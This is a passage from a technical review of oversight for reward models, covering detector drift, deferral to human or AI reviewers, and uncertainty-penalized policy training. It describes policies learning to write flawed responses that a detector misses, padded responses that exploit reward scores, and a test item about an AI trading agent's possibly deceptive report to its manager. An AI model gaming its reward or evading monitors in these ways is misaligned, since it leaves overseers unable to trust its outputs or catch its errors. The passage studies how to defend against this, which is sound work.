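| 5% | 80 | 575 | 14% | 28 |
| 10% | 89 | 1,079 | 8% | 16 |

The loosest threshold flags the most problems, but if people can review only 200 of the flagged responses, chosen at random, they would find fewer problems than with any other threshold. The team can avoid much of this loss by ranking responses and reviewing the 200 with the most extreme readings, which would find about 61 problems. The number of responses people can review would then determine the working threshold.

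### How drift changes the flags

A detector threshold that works in the first week of training may not work by the third. Here the threshold stays fixed at the 5% setting while the policy changes in three ways.

| Change in the policy | Problems in 10,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| A harmless new style raises false alarms to 15% | 100 | 1,565 | 5% | 20 |
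| Problems become ten times as common | 1,000 | 1,250 | 64% | 200 |
| The policy learns to write problems that the detector misses, so it catches only 20% | 100 | 515 | 4% | 80 |

An overseer can't tell from the flag rate alone which change has happened. The rate rises more for the harmless style than for the tenfold increase in problems, and it falls slightly when the detector stops working. Reviewing 50 random flags would easily distinguish the first two changes, because about 3 would be real problems with the harmless style and about 32 with the tenfold increase.

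The case in the last row is most likely when the detector influences training. Wang and colleagues warn that a signal used in the training loss or for early stopping comes under optimization pressure itself. If a developer penalizes flagged responses during training, the overseer should have another detector that isn't used in the penalty.

Resetting the threshold for every new version of the policy would keep the workload steady, but it would also hide drift, because the flag rate would stay near its target whatever the policy wrote. The developer should track drift with a fixed threshold and use a separate ranking to decide what people review.

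### What the overseer should see

A bare label such as "out-of-distribution" gives a reviewer little to work with. In the case where problems have become common, a more useful line might be:

> This response is unlike the reward model's training data. This flag appears on 12.5% of current responses, up from 5.8% for the starting model. People checked 50 similar responses and found that the reward model had scored 32 of them too high. The citations need checking before you rate the response.

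The first sentence describes the response without calling it bad. The rate shows whether the response is an oddity or part of a trend. The line should link to two or three similar cases with their raters' marks, so that the reviewer can see what went wrong before. The request should be specific enough to carry out. If the detector works on tokens, the display can highlight the words that triggered it.

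The reward score is better left out until the reviewer has rated the response, because the score could sway reviewers as the AI's verdicts swayed people in Jain and colleagues' experiment. This wording is a proposal that a developer would need to test in a trial like the one described earlier.

False alarms may also lead reviewers to approve flagged responses after only a glance. When only 14% of flags are right, a reviewer finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven. Mixing in a few responses already known to be bad would show whether reviewers still notice them.

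### Auditing responses without a flag

The list in the opening example would pass every check based on familiarity or disagreement, because its format is common in the training data and all five ensemble members confidently overrate it. A Bayesian head can also miss a new kind of error if the embedding doesn't capture what is new. Reviewers therefore have to spend some of their time on responses that weren't flagged.

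The team can review some random unflagged responses and still find almost as many of the problems that the detector ranks highly. If it used 50 of its 200 reviews for random unflagged responses and the other 150 for the most extreme readings, it would find about 56 of these problems instead of 61. But it would also have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any error that affects 6% or more of the unflagged responses. Fifty reviews would probably miss a rare error, but successful exploits tend to spread during training, as list formatting did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

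Reviewers should compare each sampled response with the starting model's response to the same prompt, without seeing the scores or knowing which responses were flagged. An AI judge can't fully replace them. Llama 405B recognized only 24% of the errors that the search found in the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while human annotators recognized 83%.

The team should then estimate errors separately for flagged and unflagged responses. If 3 of the 50 unflagged responses have seriously wrong scores, the best estimate for all 9,425 of them is about 565. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 1,560, but even 120 is more than the 80 problems the detector caught.

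The team can supplement the random sample with targeted checks of responses whose rewards have risen most since the start of training, and of formats or phrases that have become more common. It can also change one feature of a response at a time. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which compare how much a score changes when the formatting is altered and when the content is damaged. If rewriting a list as a paragraph lowers its score by two points but raters like both versions equally, the reward model is overrating lists, even if its ensemble members agree closely.

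## Deferring uncertain judgments to a person or a stronger judge

Flagging an uncertain judgment takes almost no resources, but every review takes a person's time or a stronger model's computing power, and the reviewer can be wrong too. A deferral rule therefore has to compare the reward model with the reviewer on the same pair of responses, then check whether the difference justifies the resources used.

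### When a second opinion pays

Let p be the probability that the reward model picks the wrong response from a pair, and q the probability that the reviewer does. The reviewer may be a person or a stronger AI judge. An error costs L and a review costs c. Accepting the reward model's judgment costs Lp on average, and deferring costs Lq + c, so deferral is cheaper when

L(p − q) > c.

The ensemble's average probability for response B over response A was 0.60, so choosing B has an error rate of p = 0.40. If a reviewer is wrong on q = 25% of such pairs, an error has a loss of L = 10 and a review adds a loss of c = 1, then accepting B has an expected loss of pL = 4 and deferring has an expected loss of qL + c = 3.5, so the pair should go to the reviewer. If p were 0.10, accepting would have an expected loss of 1, and deferring would still have 3.5. Deferring would be worse even if c were 0, because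 the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the reward model. The two options break even at p = q + c/L, which is 0.35 here.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a recognition system should refuse to answer. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) say a fixed model should defer to an expert when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least a set margin. Training such a rule is called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag train a classifier along with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should make each judgment. A developer with a finished reward model can train only the rejector, using pairs that both the reward model and the reviewers have judged.

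Preferring a dangerous medical answer may do much more harm than misranking two summaries. If L were 100 instead of 10, the break-even point would fall from 0.35 to 0.26. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that in content moderation, when some errors are worse than others, the best signal for escalation depends on the objective and isn't always the model's own confidence.

Many systems defer whenever confidence falls below a threshold, without considering how accurate the reviewer is likely to be on that case. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), this is optimal if the reviewer has the same error rate on every case. It can fail under any of three conditions that are common in reward modelling: the reviewer is a specialist who does well on only some cases, the labels are noisy, or new cases differ from the training data.

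### Measuring the reviewer on the deferred cases

The value of q should usually be the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases, not their average error rate, because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where routing by confidence raised accuracy, the crowd's majority vote was wrong on 19.4% of all sentences but on 28.7% of the deferred ones. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the deferred sentences. With L = 10 and c = 1, using the crowd's overall error rate gives a net benefit of about 1.0 per deferred sentence, while using its error rate on the deferred sentences gives only 0.08. With a slightly higher c, deferring would have been worse than keeping the AI's judgments.

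Sending people all the questions on which a model is least confident can also lower accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared crowd workers with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. On the test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time.

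Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, attribute this pattern to question difficulty. A small model and a large one both get easy questions right and very hard questions wrong, so escalation helps only on questions in between. The researchers measured how much a small model's repeated answers to the same mathematics problem differed in meaning, and found that this detected the small model's errors well (AUROC 0.871). But a signal that detects errors estimates only p, and gives no direct information about whether the large model would answer correctly.

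The value of q also goes out of date. Reviewers improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues found, and the policy learns to write responses that may be harder to judge. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose accuracy changes over time. The developer should therefore keep measuring q on recently deferred pairs, and reviewers should see the same display they use in their normal work.

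### Routing uncertain pairs to a reasoning judge

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of deferral from a reward model, sending response pairs their model was uncertain about to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their reward model takes both responses together and returns a score difference, along with an epistemic uncertainty from its Gaussian-process layer. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the system uses the score difference. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 reads the prompt and both responses and names a winner or a tie. During policy training, a tie counts as a score difference of 0 and a win as 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88 under the Bradley–Terry model.

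The training algorithm needs only these differences. The policy generates four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs, and each response receives its average difference from the other three. The judge's verdict can therefore replace any of the six comparisons without the judge scoring responses individually.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and compared their routing with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

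| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge spends longer on uncertain pairs, so it is fairer to compare the two selection methods at equal computing time than at an equal number of calls. In about 540 seconds on RewardBench, the system could send the judge either the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs or a random 42.5%. Selecting by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy, at 90.6% compared with 89.1% for random selection.

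Dividing each gain in accuracy in the published figures by the additional share of pairs sent to the judge also gives estimates of p − q at different levels of uncertainty. These estimates are approximate because the benchmark averages weight each subject equally.

| Uncertainty u | p − q on RewardBench | p − q on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1.35 to 1.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
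| 1.30 to 1.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Below 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With L = 10 and c = 1, deferral is worthwhile when p − q exceeds 0.10. That would mean sending only the pairs with u above 1.40 on RewardBench, but even the least uncertain pairs on RM-Bench. Ranking by u worked on both benchmarks, but the same value of u had a very different meaning on each. A developer therefore can't copy a threshold from one kind of data to another, and needs labelled pairs from the current policy to set it.

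Estimating uncertainty also takes compute, and the system has to do it for every pair. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that routing uses less compute than always calling the large model only if γ > k/(1 − r), where k is the number of passes through the small model needed to estimate uncertainty, γ is the compute for one large-model call measured in small-model passes, and r is the share of cases escalated. If the system defers 30% of pairs, an ensemble of five full reward models saves compute only when the judge uses at least 7.1 times as much as one reward model. For a single-pass method, like the one Xu and colleagues used, that threshold is only 1.4 times.

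### What routing did for the trained policy

Better labels should produce a better policy, but the evidence for this is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 19,500 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, another AI model compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Win rate, uncertain pairs sent | Win rate, random pairs sent |
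|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing at all three levels, and also on AlpacaEval. But the confidence intervals extend about two points in each direction, so they overlap for every comparison in the table. Sending a few random pairs to a far more accurate judge also appeared to make the policy worse than sending none. This is unlikely to be a real effect, which suggests that the noise is about as large as the differences being measured.

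Rate limits can also restrict how many judge calls a training run can make. Each batch here had 1,536 pairs, about 92 to 276 of which went to the judge, and the service accepted 200 requests a minute. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to stay within such a limit. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, whose labels could then be added to the reward model's training data. People would be much slower than the judge, so their labels would mostly help the next version of the reward model.

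### Why divided raters gain little from escalation

The 0.40 error rate for A and B can arise in two ways, and only one of them lets a reviewer reduce it by much. In the original example, three ensemble members strongly favour B and two favour A. Suppose one of the five has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A reviewer who knew which was right would always choose the response that more raters prefer, and would disagree with a randomly chosen rater on 21% of such pairs. The best possible q is therefore 0.21, and deferral could save up to 0.9 after paying for the review.

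If all five members correctly put the chance that a rater prefers the chosen response at 60%, even a perfect reviewer would disagree with 40% of raters. The best possible q would equal p, so the review would cost 1 and save nothing. Scoring against the majority vote instead doesn't help, because the reward model has already chosen the response most raters prefer.

This is why Xu and colleagues route by epistemic uncertainty rather than by how close the preference probability is to 0.5. They also let the judge declare a tie, so that when a pair is balanced, the policy doesn't learn a preference that raters don't share.

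*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested the distinction on a dataset in which many annotators had labelled each pair of sentences. With the same number of expert labels, choosing cases by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of an AI judge's error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. There was no advantage with fewer expert labels, and a simple rule that used only label counts did equally well. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems worthwhile, but a developer should try a simple rule before building a complicated one.

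### What people and AI models got right across eight datasets

The reviewers in these routing experiments were AI judges. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues studied human reviewers instead. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The safety-relevant tasks included detecting deception by an AI, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, checking facts, and predicting which of two replies a user preferred. The AI judgments came from the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and none of the tasks used a scalar reward model.

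Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. That answer was right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, and the items each got right overlapped only partly.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because choosing the human answer on those items would correct an AI error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because choosing the human answer there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For any routing rule,

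accuracy = AI accuracy + useful corrections made − harmful corrections made,

with each term as a share of all items. Deferring everything would make all the corrections of both kinds and lower accuracy by 2.8 points. A perfect router would make only the useful ones and reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

The opportunity would have been about 21.7% if people and Sonnet had made errors independently, but it was smaller because they often failed on the same items. People shared fewer errors with either model than Sonnet and Gemini shared with each other. Always choosing the better of a person's answer and a model's would have been right on 78.1% to 79.1% of the test items, compared with 74.9% for the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers. A second AI judge with similar accuracy may therefore be a less useful reviewer than a person.

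### Why the routers missed most of the opportunity

Shi and colleagues tried four measures of the AI's confidence, including its stated confidence and its agreement across five answers. They used these raw or rescaled, and combined them with three routing rules:

- choose whichever answer has the higher confidence
- choose the human answer when the AI's confidence is below a threshold
- predict from both confidence scores which answer is right

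With different datasets and displays, this made 260 configurations. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

That comparison is demanding because the better source varies by dataset, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which it was. Across all test items, choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy from 67.0% with Sonnet alone to 67.9%. This was a real gain, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

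More elaborate estimates did no better overall. With a smaller open model, Shi and colleagues tried a Bayesian method that puts a distribution over adapter weights, similar to the Laplace method for reward models. The method could score six of the eight datasets, and routing by its estimates beat both people and the model on only one. They also trained a probe on the model's internal representations to predict when people would have the advantage. This is close to learning p − q, but the probe sent 95.8% of questions to people and didn't consistently beat the better of people and the model.

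### Lost corrections under AI assistance

Other raters judged the same items with help from an AI. In one condition, Sonnet gave them three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions. But it fell sharply on the items the AI got wrong.

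| | People alone | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points on items the AI got right, so the averages hid the loss on items it got wrong. Useful corrections fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7.1% with Sonnet's help, and from 13.2% to about 8.0% with Gemini's. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy might have adopted Gemini's assistance, even though it reduced the possible gain from routing.

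For example, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then reported to its manager, mentioning the tips. Raters were asked whether the report was deceptive, and the reference answer was no. All three unassisted raters answered correctly. Sonnet's candidate answers included both yes and no, with a rationale that the report was meant to hide the basis for the trade. All three assisted raters answered yes, with lower confidence than the unassisted raters had reported. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to a person, but deferral would have corrected the error only if that person hadn't seen Sonnet's help.

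These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. The groups also differed in size, with 11 unassisted raters on the robot task and 43 in the condition with smaller questions. Differences between raters could explain some of the change. Some may also come from web search, which the AI models had when they answered the factual questions alone but not when they assisted raters. And because each model provided only one kind of help, the comparisons can't separate the effect of the display from that of the model. The fall in corrections is still consistent with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found, so a developer should treat over-reliance as likely until a randomized trial shows otherwise.

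### Why fact-checking went better

Better calibration didn't fix the weak results. Rescaling reduced the AI models' calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all datasets combined, but the error within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, because a correction fitted to a mixture of tasks can be wrong for each of them. Rescaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

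Stated confidence discriminated moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, though some of that may come from distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones. In the deception tasks that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. The signal in fact-checking doesn't seem to have been much better than Sonnet's or Gemini's. Dividing Jain and colleagues' sentences into two groups, above and below their cutoff, gives an AUROC of about 0.68, and their full confidence scale would probably do somewhat better.

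The task mix probably matters more. Jain and colleagues studied one task, in which people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. Shi and colleagues found that this advantage depends on the task. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won 33 of 50 disagreements about cultural knowledge but only 11 of 28 on reasoning puzzles. One threshold for both tasks will therefore send some questions to the weaker judge. On the factual search questions, which most resemble Jain and colleagues' task, routing between people and Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Routing between people and Gemini, which was already right on 89.2%, barely improved accuracy.

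Confidently wrong answers account for many of the missed corrections. If a model reports p = 0.02 on a pair it has misjudged, the cost rule won't defer that pair at L = 10, however good the reviewer is. On unsafe robot instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that people got right, and the rule that compares confidence kept the AI's answer each time. A threshold on Gemini's confidence chose people for only 54 of 3,163 test items and made 15 of the 418 available corrections. Errors shared by all members of a reward ensemble would be missed in the same way.

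### What the researchers propose

Shi and colleagues think the opportunity is large enough to pursue. They suggest showing reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, and asking them for their own judgment before showing any advice. They want researchers to test both ideas on confidently wrong answers, which routing by confidence may never send to people. They recommend recording time as well as accuracy, because assistance often made raters much slower without making them more accurate.

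Another proposal is to train deferral rules that account for how assistance changes the reviewer. Most learning-to-defer methods treat q as a fixed property of the expert, but a person's q can change with the display. A rule that decides case by case would also need to predict q from the case itself. In a supplementary analysis, Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would answer correctly. Its AUROC was 0.606, which is better than chance but probably too weak to support many routing decisions.

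Shi and colleagues expect that, as AI systems surpass people on more tasks, reviewers will need evidence, tests or smaller checkable questions to assess answers they couldn't have produced themselves. But breaking a task into smaller questions isn't enough. In one of their examples, Gemini's questions all favored the reply it preferred, and all three raters wrongly chose that reply.

### Writing a deferral notice

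A deferral notice should help the reviewer make an independent judgment, so it should leave out the reward model's preferred response. For A and B, it might read:

> Which response answers the question better? Both recommend a dose, so check each dose against the linked source before you choose. You can also answer "equally good" or "cannot judge".

The notice identifies the decision, gives the reviewer something specific to check, and includes a source. Reviewers can choose "Equally good" for a balanced pair, or "Cannot judge" to send the pair to someone with the right expertise instead of guessing. The two responses in each pair should appear in random order.

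After the reviewer has answered, a second message can explain why the pair was there:

> Three of five reward models preferred B and two preferred A. If you want to change your answer, note what you missed.

The developer should save both answers, estimate q from the first answer, and check whether the changes improve accuracy. The developer should also store p, the uncertainty estimate, the time taken, and the versions of the policy and reward model, so that p − q can be recalculated later for similar pairs. This design follows from the studies of over-reliance, but nobody has tested it with a reward model.

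### Sampling confident judgments for review

As with unflagged responses, reviewers should see some pairs that the rule would not defer, mixed into the same queue with the same kind of notice. The developer can use these pairs to measure q on confident cases.

One reviewer's disagreement with the reward model isn't enough to show that the model is wrong. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 3% of its high-confidence pairs and a reviewer is independently wrong on 25% of them. They will disagree on 26.5% of the pairs, but the reward model will be wrong in only about one in twelve of those disagreements. Several raters or a careful expert should therefore settle each disagreement before it is counted as a reward model error. They should also check some of the pairs on which the two agree, since both can make the same mistake.

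Under purely random sampling, most reviews would go to pairs where an error does little harm. The developer can instead sample high-stakes pairs more heavily and correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose there are 9,000 confident pairs, of which 1,000 concern medical or safety advice. Reviewers check 100 of these and find 8 errors, then check 100 of the other 8,000 and find 2. Each reviewed pair represents 10 pairs in the high-stakes group and 80 in the other, so the estimated total is 8 × 10 + 2 × 80 = 240 errors, or 2.7%. Without the correction, 10 errors in 200 reviews would give an estimate of 5%.

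The developer can then use the cost rule to decide whether to review every high-stakes pair despite the reward model's confidence. With p = 0.08, L = 100 and a panel of raters that costs 5 per pair, review is worthwhile if the panel is wrong on fewer than 3% of pairs. But 8 errors in 100 is consistent with a true error rate from about 4% to 15%. At 4%, even a perfect panel would cost more than it saved, so the developer should check more of these pairs before sending all 1,000 to the panel.

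## Limiting optimization where the reward is uncertain

Reviewers can correct only a small share of the rewards in a training run. Among the rest, a developer can automatically lower the uncertain ones, which reduces the policy's incentive to write responses with uncertain rewards. An overseer then has to decide how strong the penalty should be and when to stop a run even with the penalty in place.

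### Three rules for turning five scores into one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores into a single reward. Applied to responses A and B, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Worst member | 1.8 | 0.8 | A |
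| Mean minus λ times variance | 2.0 − 0.025λ | 2.5 − 2.29λ | B for small λ, A once λ exceeds 0.22 |

Coste and colleagues calculate the variance using a divisor of K, the number of members, instead of K − 1, which would move the switching point to 0.28. A developer who copies a value of λ from a paper should check which divisor the paper uses.

Using the mean score is not cautious, because one ensemble member that badly overrates a response still raises the reward. Using the lowest score needs no tuning, but one stray low score then determines the reward. The variance penalty falls between the two in how cautious it is.

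All three need scores with a common zero point. In the earlier example where two members add a constant to their scores, the worst-member rule would switch to B.

### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from one expression. Suppose an adversary can shift weight between the ensemble members to make a response look as bad as possible, but pays a price for moving away from equal weights. With weights q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1, the adversary minimizes

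Σ q_k r_k + β Σ q_k log(K q_k).

The second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to exp(−r_k/β), so low-scoring members count for more. Putting these weights back into the expression leaves

cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the plain average over members.

At β = 1, members 3 and 5 receive 91% of the weight for response B. The weighted average of its scores falls to 1.09, and adding the penalty of 0.58 gives a cautious reward of 1.67. Response A's cautious reward is 1.99, so A is now preferred.

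The three rules follow from different values of β:

- When β is very large, moving the weights is too expensive, and the result is the mean.
- When β approaches zero, moving them is free, and the result is the worst member's score.
- In between, expanding the logarithm gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, plus smaller terms. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the smaller terms vanish and the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact.

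B's scores form two clusters, so the Gaussian version is only approximate, giving 1.36 at β = 1. Most of the gap comes from dividing by K − 1 to estimate the variance, since dividing by K would give 1.58.

The approximation gets much worse at the small values of β that are common in policy training. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives B a score of 0.93, while the Gaussian version gives it −8.95, even though no member scored B below 0.8. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. They also note that the β in this formula need not equal the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy. A developer who uses a small KL coefficient should use a larger β in the formula, because otherwise λ = 1/(2β) will be very large.

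### What the formula assumes about calibration

The formula assumes that the ensemble members' scores form a calibrated distribution of the true reward. If the real uncertainty has twice the standard deviation of the ensemble, the variance penalty is only a quarter of what it should be. Hahami and colleagues add that standard preference training harms calibration, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They suggest collecting annotators' confidence and training on it with the Brier score.

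Calibration alone doesn't justify a penalty, though. If each member is equally likely to be right, B beats A by 0.5 on average, and an overseer who cares only about average quality should choose B. A penalty makes sense when a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good. It also makes sense when the mean is probably too high, as it often is for responses that a policy found by searching for high scores. But the ensemble isn't calibrated on those responses, so the formula's assumption fails.

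### Early tests of the three rules

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, for their main experiments. They used the same data for all five and varied only the random seed. In place of human raters, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

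In the first experiment, each of the three rules was used to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. With clean labels, all three ended about 30% above the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75%, but the mean began to overoptimize, while the two cautious rules did not. Percentage gains in a reward depend on where zero falls on the scale, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

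Policy training was harder to control. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 3,000 steps. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also reduced the final true reward. Ensembles of four or five models did better than ensembles of three, and a wide range of λ values worked.

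With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the ensemble's members agreed. In this experiment, the larger reward model confirmed that these responses were better. A developer without a known true reward couldn't have learned that from the variance.

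### One worst case for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the reward model could be wrong about all of them in the worst way at once. Their method, AdvPO, instead searches for a single set of final-layer weights under which the policy as a whole scores worst.

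The method builds a matrix M from the embeddings of all the training responses, much like the curvature matrix of a Bayesian head. M and a radius b define a region of plausible weights around the trained ones. The policy maximizes its reward under the worst weights in that region, relative to reference responses such as good human-written answers. The search for the worst weights has an exact solution, which subtracts

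b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references.

Take the earlier embedding with one entry for politeness and one for technicality, with M = diag(100, 4) and b = 1. Suppose the policy's response to one prompt is one unit more technical than its reference, and its response to another prompt is one unit less technical. Each difference has an uncertainty of 0.5, so penalizing each one separately would give an average penalty of 0.5. But the two differences cancel in g, so AdvPO's penalty is zero. Any weights that overrate the first response relative to its reference underrate the second by the same amount.

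Comparing with references also keeps the method from becoming too cautious, if the references are good. Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two sets of human preferences, and had GPT-4 and human labellers judge the responses. The table shows how often AdvPO's responses won and lost; the rest were ties.

| AdvPO's opponent | Conversations: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
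|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with separate penalties from the same uncertainty estimate | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the references, so much of the gain came from good reference summaries rather than from the treatment of uncertainty. On conversations, where the references were of mixed quality, giving them to PPO changed the lead little.

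Another limitation of M is that it sums the embeddings of individual responses, while preference labels constrain only the differences between them. A feature that every training response shared would therefore appear thoroughly tested, even though no rater had compared responses with and without it.

### A KL penalty weighted by variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, change the KL penalty rather than the reward. They multiply the penalty on each response by the variance of its reward, so the policy can move freely toward responses with reliable scores but is penalized heavily for favouring uncertain ones. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary optimization had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 0.15% for the weighted version.

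They then trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies in each of seven settings. The average true reward was statistically the same for both kinds, but the variance-aware policies' rewards varied less, and those policies were less likely to end up worse than the starting model. With GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble of ten reward models, that risk fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six settings, it fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

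Those six settings are weak evidence about real reward errors. A language model gave each response a range of possible scores, the training reward was a random draw from the range, and the true reward was its midpoint. By construction, errors averaged to zero and no shared error was possible. The weighting also changes the overall strength of the KL penalty, so some of the benefit may have come from policies staying closer to the reference policy. A comparison with ordinary policies trained under a stronger KL penalty would have tested this.

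The paper's formula for the best policy needs a correction as well. Banerjee and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(βσ²)), where π₀ is its starting probability, R its estimated reward and σ² the variance. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one actually gives

π = π₀ · exp((R − c)/(βσ²) − 1),

where c is a constant for each prompt. Without c, the result depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale, and subtracting 3 from every score would switch the preference from A to B. The experiments optimized the original objective directly, so this error doesn't affect them.

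The corrected formula also shows that, as a side effect, the objective favors responses that look certain even when they earn no extra reward. If two responses have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, but the variances of A and B, the best policy writes the more certain one 81% of the time, whatever the value of β.

### UARM's weights for group-based updates

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. To compute a response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

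Pan and colleagues show how one unreliable score can distort a group of four responses. The prompt is a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8.0, and a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0. The group's mean is 9.0, so the padded response gets an advantage of +1.66, while the good one gets −0.15 and is discouraged by training.

UARM uses the width of each response's conformal interval to correct this:

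1. Convert each width into a noise variance.
2. Subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards. The remainder, S, is the estimated variance of true quality.
3. Multiply each response's advantage by S/(S + its own noise variance), and divide by √S instead of the group's standard deviation.

In the first step, Pan and colleagues calculate the noise's standard deviation by dividing the interval's full width by z, which is 1.645 for a 90% interval. They should divide by 2z, because a Gaussian interval extends zσ on each side of its centre. Their error doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance.

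To see the effect, suppose the padded response has an interval 19.74 wide and the other three have intervals 3.29 wide.

| | GRPO | UARM as printed | UARM with the width divided by 2z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise standard deviation, padded response | Not used | 12 | 6 |
| Weight on the padded response | 1 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Advantage of the padded response | +1.66 | +0.17 | +0.92 |
| Advantage of the good response | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

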